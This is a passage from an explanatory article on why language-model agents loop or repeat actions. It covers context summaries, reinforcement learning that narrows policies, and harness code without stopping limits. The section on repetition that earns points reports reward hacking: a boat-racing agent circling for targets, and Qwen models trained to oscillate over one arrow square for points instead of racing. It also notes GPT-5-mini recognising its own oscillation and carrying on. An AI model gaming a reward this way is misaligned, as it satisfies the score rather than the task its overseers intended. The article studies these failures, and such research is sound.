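Wan and colleagues also trained the models to resist repeating their past actions. At the same point in a run, they had the model choose one action after seeing a long history and another after seeing a short one. They then used preference training, which makes a model favour one response over another, to make it favour the action chosen with the short history, so nobody had to judge which action was better. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history, and its diagonal attention fell by about 11%. Llama-3.1-8B hardly improved. Because the training may have changed other things, Wan and colleagues do not claim that diagonal attention causes the poor scores. They also measured scores rather than loops, so it is unclear how much the training affects repetition itself.

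### Forgetting what the agent has already done

An agent can loop more when it has less of the record, so the record doesn't only encourage repetition. Chen and colleagues found this in CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into tasks that an agent solves through many small tool calls. Whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, their harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and had the model summarise everything in between. This raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate, the share of its runs that loop, from 29.0% to 57.3%. With a threshold of 2,048 tokens, the rate reached 64.7%.

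Most of the other models that Chen and colleagues tested also looped more with summaries:

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

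The Gemini figures cover only tasks that ran long enough to trigger a summary, and they compare both settings on the same tasks. Over all 300 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 21.3% to 34.3%. The thresholds for triggering a summary are very low (1,400 tokens for Gemini), and a deployed agent can usually use far more tokens before it needs one.

To test whether the missing record caused the repetition, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the context at 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs, each just before the agent chose its next action. They tested each context with and without the latest completed call and its result. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

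The logs of whole runs fit this. With summaries, the agent repeated word for word a call that was still in its context in 25.2% of runs, close to the 29.0% for an agent with the full history. In another 32.1% of runs, it repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. Forgetting can therefore explain nearly all the extra loops that occur with summaries, but not the loops that occur with the full history in context.

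Chen and colleagues tested several summaries designed to list the actions an agent has tried. The loop rate was 57.3% with the ordinary summary, 52.0% with a trace of all executed calls, 54.0% with added warnings and 62.7% with a ledger of tried actions. These results are surprising because, in a separate test, a one-line note in the summary reduced repetition almost as much as the original record did. At 150 points where the agent had looped, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 43.3% of samples with no record, 16.5% with the note and 15.3% with the original record. The researchers wrote those notes, so they were accurate, but in a real run the 8-billion-parameter model has to write its own ledger and may leave out or garble the entry that matters. Chen and colleagues instead stress that agents often fail to use a record they do have, so they train the model.

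In all six models compared, runs with loops failed more often than runs without them. Under compression, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Task difficulty probably explains some of this gap, since harder tasks take more steps and give the agent more chances to loop. When training removed most of the loops, two larger Qwen models solved about seven percentage points more tasks, but Qwen3-8B barely improved. Loops therefore seem to cause only some of the failures.

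### What a summary loses

A summary can contain the right facts and still change what the agent does next. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* with MiniMax-M3, a much larger model released in June 2026. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications where an agent can look up anything it has forgotten, so a summary doesn't permanently destroy information.

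Researchers restored the state of the applications at 590 points where the harness had compressed the agent's history into a summary, then let the agent continue for up to five actions. They ran 4,640 continuations, some from the raw history and others from the summary. The first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to cause an error with the summary than with the raw history. Repeated calls were only 3 points more common at the first action, but the difference grew at the second and persisted. The agent seems to make an error first because it lacks some detail, and then repeat earlier calls to retrieve it.

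Min and colleagues also measured how much the latest steps still influenced the agent after compression. They sampled 24 next actions with each version of the context and measured how much their distribution differed from the one the full history produced, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when the raw latest steps followed an older summary, 0.233 when a new summary covered them instead, and 0.289 when they were missing. The new summary therefore preserved about 40% of the raw steps' effect.

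An agent may also fail to notice that it has finished. At the last decision before the end of a task, MiniMax-M3 ended the run in 67% of samples with the full history, but in only 45% with a summary at the tightest limit, about 2,000 tokens. When the harness dropped the oldest steps and kept the newest ones intact, the model ended the run in 77% of samples. But at the same limit, it solved only 42.2% of tasks with old steps dropped, compared with 72.8% with summaries.

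The instructions for writing the summary strongly affect how many tasks an agent solves. Min and colleagues had the model write three summaries at each of twelve points where the history was compressed, and ranked them by how many errors and repeats followed. They then gave a model the best and worst summary for each point and had it rewrite the instructions. On 168 test tasks, MiniMax-M3 solved 85.7% with the full history, 71.4% with the summary instructions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and 77.1% with the new ones. Kimi-K2.7-Code solved 82.7% with the full history, 46.1% with OpenClaw's instructions and 84.5% with the new ones.

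This is consistent with the poor results of the action ledgers. A ledger guards against one particular error, while the new instructions were based on observing which summaries led to trouble. The models were also far better than Qwen3-8B at writing and using summaries. Min and colleagues did not report loop rates for the new instructions, but on hard tasks the agent took about as many steps as it did with the full history, as one would expect if it was no longer repeating earlier steps.

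### Why the same record can cause and prevent repetition

In Gumaan's test, adding a record raised the failed call's share from 0.06 to 0.54, but in Chen and colleagues' deletion test, having a record lowered repetition from 48.8% to 3.3%. The experiments differ in several ways, any of which might explain the conflict.

The most obvious difference is model size. Gumaan's largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, while Chen and colleagues' smallest has 8 billion. Within each family that Gumaan tested, the larger model showed a weaker effect because it copied less, not because it understood errors better. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that point moves to between 20 and 79 billion depending on which model is left out, so Gumaan does not treat it as a prediction.

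Larger models still pick up errors from their context, and size alone doesn't explain why the best models resist them better. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models a problem along with a wrong solution and asked them to check it before solving the problem afresh. On ten hard problems from the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 56% to 31% and Qwen3-32B's from 65% to 41%, so having four times as many parameters barely reduced the drop. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, lost less than one point on these problems, though GPT-5 lost about six points on two other contests.

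Reasoning before each answer may affect whether models repeat past errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, adding one number from a table each time. They edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no more resistant. The effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Cheng and colleagues' models also reasoned first, but this did not protect them from the influence of earlier errors. This may be because a model can easily recompute a sum at every step, but may have no better approach to use when its context contains a wrong solution.

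Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-0.5B gave opposite results in two experiments. In Gumaan's smallest free-running test, where the model chose its own calls, deleting the record raised the share of repeats among its failures from 31% to 80%, which agrees with Chen and colleagues. In the other experiment, the model repeated a call more readily with a record than without one.

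Whether the recorded call failed could also matter, since the agent still needs an answer after a failed search but not after one that returned the right coordinates. Chen and colleagues' results support this for Qwen3-8B. When sampled at points just before it had made a call, the model chose that call in 73.7% of samples. Adding a note that the agent had considered the call, along with what the call would return, lowered the rate to 29.0%. A note without the result had no effect. The model also repeated calls more often when an earlier call had returned something different, which made checking again reasonable. With the full record in view, it repeated the call in 51.7% of samples in those cases, compared with 16.5% at the points where it had looped.

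Gumaan's models barely made this distinction. Replacing the error message with a report of success changed the probability of a repeat by less than one nat on average, far less than the effect of copying. Cheng and colleagues told larger models outright that the solution was wrong, and most of them still did much worse than with no solution at all. In a number puzzle, the new answers were also closer in structure to the wrong one than fresh attempts were. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that when seven open models answered hard science questions incorrectly, more than 75% of their answers repeated a mistake already in the context. Some of those matches are due to chance, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options.

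So the outcome of a call makes a difference in some models, but it can't account for the reversal within Qwen2.5-0.5B, because the calls had failed in both experiments. In the first experiment, Gumaan made up faulty calls that the model would hardly ever have written by itself, so a record of one introduces an error the model was unlikely to make. In the free runs, the model chose the calls itself, so its context already made them likely. Deleting the record returns the model to a context in which the bad call is its first choice.

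Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Qwen3-8B chose the call in 73.7% of samples before making it and in 4.9% immediately afterwards. In Gumaan's terms, this is a corrective gain of roughly $\log(73.7/4.9)$, or +2.7 nats. The call was likely enough at first for its probability to fall a long way, whereas Gumaan's made-up calls started so close to zero that they could hardly become less likely. The protection weakened as the run went on, and by the time the agent looped, the rate was back up to 16.5%, even though the record was still in its context.

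Clipping removes most of the record, but it still improved Wan and colleagues' scores. It doesn't return the agent to an earlier context, because the latest round stays and the game has moved on. At their temperature of 0.8, the same context can also lead to different actions. In a game like 2048, the current board contains nearly everything the agent needs. The file agent is worse off, because an empty search of "archive" doesn't show that it has already searched "reports".

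Agents sometimes did worse with a shortened history on tasks that depend on memory. When Chen and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's history from twelve rounds to six in CodeGym, its loop rate was 37.0%, compared with 29.0% with the full history, although the cut took effect in only 44% of runs. GPT-4o-mini did best with clipping on average, but in the household tasks, where an agent has to remember which cupboards it has already opened, it scored 62.0 with the full history and 54.5 with clipping.

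The record a harness should keep therefore depends on the model and the task. The file agent needs some record of its failed search, but not five verbatim copies. For a model with a billion parameters, even one verbatim copy can do harm, and a short description is safer. The form hardly matters for Qwen3-8B, which repeated a call in 15.3% of samples when the record quoted the call in full and in 17.6% when a single line described it.

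## How training creates fixed routines and how it can remove them

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Most reasoning models and many agents are trained this way. The training can produce a model that repeats itself, either because repetition raises the reward or because the alternatives become so unlikely that the model stops trying them.

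### When repetition earns points

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The agent was a game-playing program, not a language model. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, though most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could keep turning in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

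The boat gained points on every circle, unlike the file agent, which gains nothing by repeating a failed search. More randomness or a better memory would not have stopped the circling, because leaving the lagoon would have lowered the boat's score. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that is meant to make the real goal easier to learn. Here the shaping reward made going in circles the best policy instead of finishing the race. OpenAI suggested letting the agent learn from human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish.

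A much smaller boat race shows how this happens. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and four of the squares have arrows pointing clockwise. Entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction earns 3 points, and every step subtracts 1. A lap takes eight steps and earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$ points, or half a point per step. Stepping onto an arrow and back off takes two steps and earns $3 - 2 = 1$ point, which is also half a point per step, so the reward doesn't favor laps. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained ten small networks on a different score, which counts net progress around the track, and all ten learned to do laps.

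*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gave this race to language models as text, without explaining the rules. In one run, GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two squares after step 36. A few steps later, it noted in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but it continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the circuit from the grid alone and completed laps with almost no mistakes.

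Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to earn points. Before training, the models scored badly on both points and progress. Afterwards, all four went back and forth over one arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points in 50 steps, close to the 24 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned with laps, but their net progress was near zero.

The researchers attribute the back-and-forth routine to a lack of exploration, since the models found a rewarding move at once and never tried a lap. That is probably part of the cause, but a lap earns no more reward than going back and forth, so training would not have favored laps even if a model had tried one. A small bonus for less predictable text made no difference, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

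### How training narrows a policy

Çağatan and Zhao used a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets an advantage that compares its reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. It can't reinforce an action that appears in none of the attempts. Suppose the file agent starts by searching "archive" in 5% of its attempts. In a group of four, the size that Çağatan and Zhao used, there is a $0.95^4$, or 81%, chance that no attempt starts this way. If searching "reports" works on some of the tasks, training makes it more common and "archive" rarer. Once only 1% of attempts start with "archive", 96% of groups don't include it, even if it is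 the better choice on many tasks.

Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution $q$ is:

$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$$

Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally likely. *STARE* (2026) reports that in long training runs with GRPO and similar methods, entropy often falls quickly, the attempts in a group become alike, and a higher temperature only delays the process. But *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) cites several studies in which models improved without this fall in entropy.

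Lower entropy is not always a loss. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy can fall because the model makes fewer errors, has fewer ways of wording the same solution, or has lost solutions that worked. Total entropy does not distinguish between these causes.

### Giving the same wrong answer again

A narrow policy does the most harm when the answer it gives most often is wrong. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with one attempt per problem. They then gave it five attempts per problem, and after each mistake told it only to try again. On about 70% of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

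Models released by other groups also gave fewer distinct answers over several turns after reinforcement learning than before it, in every pair compared. The share of new answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion.

Liu and colleagues link repetition to entropy with a short proof. If a model draws two answers independently from the same distribution $q$, the probability that they match is

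$$\text{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-H(q)}$$

A policy that chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 repeats itself with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Its entropy is 0.325 nats, so the lower bound on its repeat rate is $e^{-0.325}$, or 0.72. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the repeat rate and the bound are both 0.5. With 0.99 and 0.01, the repeat rate is 0.98 and the bound is 0.95.

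The sum on the left is the average of $q(y)$ over answers drawn from $q$. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, which here is $-H(q)$. As entropy approaches zero, the bound approaches one, so two answers drawn independently from the policy are almost certain to be the same.

The proof assumes a fixed policy that ignores its earlier answers, but the tested model had those answers in its context, along with the request to try again. So the bound shows how often a model repeats itself if it doesn't use the feedback, but it doesn't explain why the model fails to use it. The earlier answers may even have made repetition more likely, as failed calls did in Gumaan's small models.

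A model that uses the feedback can do far better. If the right answer is the one with probability 0.1, a fixed policy has a 41% chance of finding it within five attempts, while a policy that never repeats a failed answer always finds it by the second attempt.

Liu and colleagues trained models to behave more like the second policy by giving them several attempts during training as well. In the version with a penalty for repetition, a correct answer on attempt $t$ earns $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so earlier is better. The whole run then loses

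$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right)$$

where $E$ is the number of different answers in $T$ attempts and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Five identical answers cost $0.8\lambda$, and five different ones cost nothing. The share of different answers rose from 80% to over 90% as training went on.

Training with several attempts per problem also improved results. After ordinary single-attempt training, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters solved 79.7% of the test problems within five attempts. After training with five attempts per problem, it solved 88.5%. The same change raised the result for a model with 7 billion parameters from 85.1% to 93.0%.

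### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

Training on tasks with many steps can narrow an agent's reasoning as well as its answers. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models on simple games, including a choice between two gambles and a walk across a frozen lake. Early in training, the models reasoned about the gambles in many ways. Later they wrote the same phrases every time, and in some of the games their results collapsed.

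The researchers call this the echo trap. The model trains on its own attempts, so reasoning that happened to earn a reward becomes more common in the next batch, where training can reinforce it again.

The spread of rewards between attempts at the same task often fell before performance collapsed. In one run on the frozen lake, it dropped sharply at training step 40, while the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the tasks where rewards varied most. When they kept three quarters of the tasks, training on the frozen lake stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100, and when they kept half, it didn't collapse at all.

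Many of the same researchers later found a kind of collapse that is harder to see. In Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, an agent's reasoning varied from one attempt to the next but no longer depended on the task. They call this template collapse. To separate the two kinds of variety, let $X$ be the context and $Z$ the reasoning that the model writes in it. The total entropy of the reasoning is

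$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies when the context stays the same. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much knowing the reasoning narrows down which context produced it.

Suppose the file agent is equally often in two situations. In one it has just found nothing in "reports", and in the other it has just found nothing in "archive". A healthy agent has two ways of putting its thoughts in the first situation and two others in the second, and picks between them at random. An agent with template collapse picks at random from the same four sentences in both. Entropy here is in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit:

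| Agent | Variety within a situation | Dependence on the situation | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Template collapse | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Both agents have the same total entropy, and the collapsed one varies more within a situation, so someone who watched only entropy would see nothing wrong. But the collapsed agent's reasoning doesn't depend on which folder was empty, even though the record of the failed search is in its context. The reasoning therefore can't direct the agent to the other folder.

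To detect this, Wang and colleagues compute how probable a piece of reasoning would be under each prompt in the batch. Reasoning that depends on the task should be most probable under its own prompt. With 64 prompts and complete template collapse, the most probable prompt would be the right one about 1.6% of the time, the same as guessing. One version of this measure correlated only moderately with final performance (0.39), but the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse results.

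The proposed cause is a weak reward signal. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing. More generally, the pull $g$ that the reward exerts on the model for a task $x$ is limited by the variance of the rewards, where $C$ is a constant:

$$|g(x)| \le C\sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid X = x)}$$

Besides the reward, training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for entropy. The strength of each varies little from task to task, so when the reward signal is weak, they dominate and gradually erase the differences in how the model responds to different tasks. The entropy bonus can keep the wording varied while this happens.

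As in the earlier study, the remedy is to train only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. This made reasoning depend more on the task and improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. But this method drops every task the agent always fails, so it can't help with a routine that never succeeds.

### Knowing the better action without taking it

Some agents work out the right action and then take another. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on a game with several buttons. Each button pays a random amount around an average unknown to the player, who has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A good player tries every button before settling on one.

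The models stopped trying new buttons too early. Given ten buttons, the model with 2 billion parameters tried four on average, and those with 9 and 27 billion tried six or seven. All three tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth press. When they didn't write out their reasoning, they tried only two or three buttons.

In another test, Schmied and colleagues gave the models a made-up history in which one button appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest did so only 14% of the time, but it still favored the best button it had already tried over untried ones. The researchers suspect that models learn to copy frequent actions when they are trained to imitate text, before any reinforcement learning.

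To test whether the largest model knew a better strategy, the researchers asked it to use a standard algorithm called UCB. UCB adds a bonus to each button's average payout so far, with larger bonuses for buttons that have been pressed fewer times. The player then presses the button with the highest total. The model wrote out the algorithm, did the calculation and chose a button.

It correctly calculated which button to press 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Similarly, in the boat race, GPT-5-mini noted that it was oscillating and carried on. A written plan to leave a loop is therefore weak evidence that the agent will leave it.

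Further training helped when Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on the payouts. The smallest model at first tried fewer buttons, but by the end it tried 12% more than before training. When the history contained up to ten repeats of one button, the share of its presses that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but after many repeats that share stayed high. Giving an extra point for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The test with UCB used the largest model, which they did not train, so these results are little evidence of whether training would make that model's choices match its calculations.

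Reinforcement learning made models repeat themselves more in Liu and colleagues' study and less in the button-game study, probably because of whether the reward covers one attempt or many. A model that gets one attempt per problem gains nothing from finding a second approach. In the button game, a model that finds a better button on the fifth press can earn more reward by using it for the next 45.

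### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues, who measured how often agents loop in CodeGym, also developed DeLoop, a method for training agents to stop looping. It needs no reward and nobody to judge the agent's work, because the agent's own runs contain both the mistake and a way out of it.

The method first runs the agent on training tasks and replaces the older part of its history with summaries, which makes loops more common. A program then flags every looping action. In the task about clusters of servers, the agent's repeated search becomes the rejected action, $y^-$. The preferred action, $y^+$, is the first later action that is neither looping nor identical to the rejected call. In this task, it is the call that marks the server as visited.

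Both actions are paired with the context $x$ just before the repeated search, as if the agent had been choosing between them then. A run produces a pair only if the agent gets out of the loop, but the run doesn't have to succeed. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from runs that failed. Filtering by reward variance would have discarded many of these tasks.

The training itself is a form of preference training called direct preference optimization (DPO). It compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

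$$z = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta z), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

At the start the two models are identical, so $z$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as $z$ rises, and $z$ rises when, compared with the original model, the way out becomes more likely or the repeated call becomes less likely. The constant $\beta$, here 0.05, sets how large $z$ must be before the loss levels off.

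In the training logs, nearly all of the change came from the repeated call. Its average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action, the way out, fell from −44.0 to −51.1. That makes $z = -7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9$ and $\beta z$ about 4.2, for a loss of about 0.014. The model met the training objective even though the preferred action had become less likely.

On 300 new tasks, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. Chen and colleagues also trained it on the same kind of loops in other ways:

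| Training | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| DPO (DeLoop) | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| IPO, which limits how far apart the two actions move | 11.7% | 24.0% |
| KTO, which scores each action separately | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DPO with an added reward for copying the way out | 27.0% | 21.3% |
| Copying the way out only | 37.7% | 21.3% |

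The two methods that train the model to copy the action that exits the loop did worst. A model that learns only what to do instead is still likely to repeat the call. But the choice of preferred action also matters. When a random action from the same history replaced it, the loop rate was 41.9%.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Penalizing each looping action gave a loop rate of 15.0%, compared with 47.3% for a single reward at the end of a run for avoiding loops. The researchers didn't try GRPO with a reward for solving the task, because that reward would come only once per run. Even when they rewarded each action that matched a known correct one, the attempts earned different rewards in only 2.7% of groups. In the other groups, every attempt earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. This is the weak signal that *RAGEN-2* describes.

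### Whether fewer loops mean more solved tasks

Loop rates fell in every model that Chen and colleagues trained, but success rose much more in some than in others:

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 26.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% |
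| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

The two larger Qwen3 models improved most, but size doesn't fully explain the gains, since Qwen3.5-9B is barely larger than Qwen3-8B and gained 5.6 points. The models that gained most were already solving more than a third of the tasks. Stopping repetition doesn't help a model solve a task it can't do. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, training mostly recovered the performance they had lost by using summaries instead of the full history, with which they had solved 54.0% and 46.7% of tasks.

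An agent can also avoid loops by doing less. Suppose it can't tell new actions from repeats, and each action after the first summary has a probability of at least $\delta$ of being a repeat. To average at most $\varepsilon$ repeats per task, it can take at most $\varepsilon/\delta$ actions after that summary on average. With $\delta = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.4 actions per task, so the agent does almost nothing after the first summary.

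Something similar happened when the researchers raised the learning rate, which makes each training update larger. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the model took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks.

With the normal settings, DeLoop cut the average run from 15 steps to fewer than five. To see what replaced the loops, Chen and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at 250 points where it had looped and checked its next action under greedy decoding. After training, the agent repeated the looping call in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%, but it took the recorded way out no more often (19.2%, compared with 20.8% before). It mainly learned to stop rather than recover, giving its final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

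Stopping early didn't make the trained agent's answers worse. On the 164 tasks it usually finished within four steps, it solved 30.1%, the same share as the untrained agent, but took an average of 2.7 steps instead of 13.0. Shorter runs also don't fully explain the drop in the loop rate. Between the sixth and tenth steps, 4.1% of the trained agent's actions were loops, compared with 22.3% before training. But in runs longer than 15 steps, 25.7% of the trained agent's actions were still loops, so DeLoop worked less well there.

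Training also removed some useful repetition. Repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%. When checking again made sense because an earlier call had returned a different result, the repeat rate fell from 51.7% to 36.1%. An agent trained this way may stop checking a download before the download finishes.

To make the training more general, the researchers added 4,635 pairs from household tasks and work in a computer terminal. Qwen3-8B then solved 30.3% of the CodeGym tasks, with a loop rate of 10.1%. They tested the same model in four other environments:

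| Environment | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 55.2% | 27.6% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL (household tasks, different harness) | 79.0% | 73.5% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| AppWorld (phone and web applications) | 73.7% | 40.9% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) | 96.5% | 83.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

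Success fell slightly in AppWorld and ScienceWorld. None of the training pairs came from either one, and the untrained model already failed more than 90% of their tasks. The result was similar on 830 web research questions, where the loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% and accuracy did not change.

Looping fell less in a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, but its success rate rose more. After training only on CodeGym, it still looped in 54.5% of its ALFWorld runs, down from 64.9%, and solved 42.5% of tasks, up from 33.6%.

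## Loops caused by the surrounding software and by other agents

After each step the model chooses, the harness determines whether the run continues. Many harnesses continue for as long as the model requests tools, so a model that never stops requesting them will run until someone notices and stops it or the money runs out.

### When only the model can end the run

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this failure an infinite agentic loop. They define it as a path through the software that returns to its start and repeats without an effective limit, where each round either takes a resource-intensive step, such as calling the model, a tool or another agent, or adds to the stored text.

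The rounds of an infinite agentic loop don't have to be alike, so it is a different fault from the loops that Chen and colleagues count. The file agent that tries one spelling after another is in an infinite agentic loop if nothing limits its searches. If it searches "reports" 25 times and then reaches a step limit, it has repeated itself, but the loop isn't infinite because the limit ended the run.

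Hou and colleagues found an example in Bisheng, an open-source project. One part of its code connects to models from the Chinese company Moonshot and lets them search the web. It works like this:

1. The code sends the message history to the model.
2. It reads the reply and a label that gives the reason the model stopped writing.
3. If the reply requests a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the history.
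4. If the label is "tool_calls", the code goes back to step 1. Otherwise it returns the reply.

The only planned exit is in step 4, and it depends on what the model has just written. If the model has enough information, it writes an answer and the cycle ends. But the code has no limit on searches or time, so nothing stops a model that keeps searching.

The cost per round also rises, because the model reads the whole history every time. Suppose the history starts at 2,000 tokens and each round adds 500. Over $n$ calls, the model reads

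$$2000n + 500\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. That is about 2.7 million for 100 calls and 10.4 million for 200, so doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the reading.

The same code can also loop without the history growing. If the model's first request is for a tool other than web search, the code skips the remaining requests and adds nothing to the history. The label is still "tool_calls", so the code sends the model the same messages again. Under greedy decoding, the model would repeat the same request and the loop would never end.

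### Limits that miss the repeated path

Common frameworks for building agents let developers limit the number of steps or turns, but developers sometimes leave these limits out, switch them off, or put them in the wrong place.

Suppose the file agent's harness stops every run after ten steps. A second program checks whether the answer contains a total for March and, if it doesn't, starts the agent again. Each restart resets the step count to zero, so after $k$ rejections the agent may have taken $10(k+1)$ steps, although no run has exceeded its limit. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit the number of restarts or count steps across all runs.

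IAL-Scan, a program by Hou and colleagues, looks for missing limits by reading an agent's code without running it. It draws a graph of the model calls, tool calls and updates to stored text, and connects two of them wherever one can lead to the other. Some of these connections don't appear in the agent's own code, because the framework makes them when the agent runs. The program then finds paths that return to their starting point and discards those that a limit covers. GPT-5.5 filters the rest, and two of the researchers check what remains.

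The researchers scanned 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, containing 33.4 million lines of code. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, GPT-5.5 kept 74, and they confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those scanned. The other six had a limit in a place where the program didn't detect it.

| What can repeat without a limit | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 |
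| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation and similar feedback | 5 |

An assistant that Nvidia published as a template for developers can get stuck in a loop when the model returns an empty reply. The code adds a message telling the model to "Respond with a real output" and calls it again, with no limit on the number of retries. In another project, LiteRAG, the code asks the model for a plan. If the plan is badly formatted, the code ignores the resulting error and repeats the same call until it gets one in the right format.

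Here, a "confirmed failure" means a place in the code where a run could go on forever. Hou and colleagues didn't run the projects to see how often this happens, and a project may work for years if its model always stops by itself.

The scan also misses some failures. It covers only eight frameworks and Python code, and it has trouble with stopping rules that a developer wrote from scratch or that depend on something outside the program. Hou and colleagues also had Codex and GPT-5.5 search a subset of the projects directly, and this search flagged 239 other places, seven of which were real failures. In three runs over the same 340 candidates, the filtering kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. No scan of this kind can find an agent that wastes all the steps a working limit allows, because that depends on what the model writes during the run.

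### Agents that keep each other running

When two agents exchange messages, a loop can span both of their harnesses. The first agent sends a message and its run ends normally. The message starts a run of the second agent, whose reply starts a new run of the first. A step limit on each run doesn't stop the loop, because every run is short.

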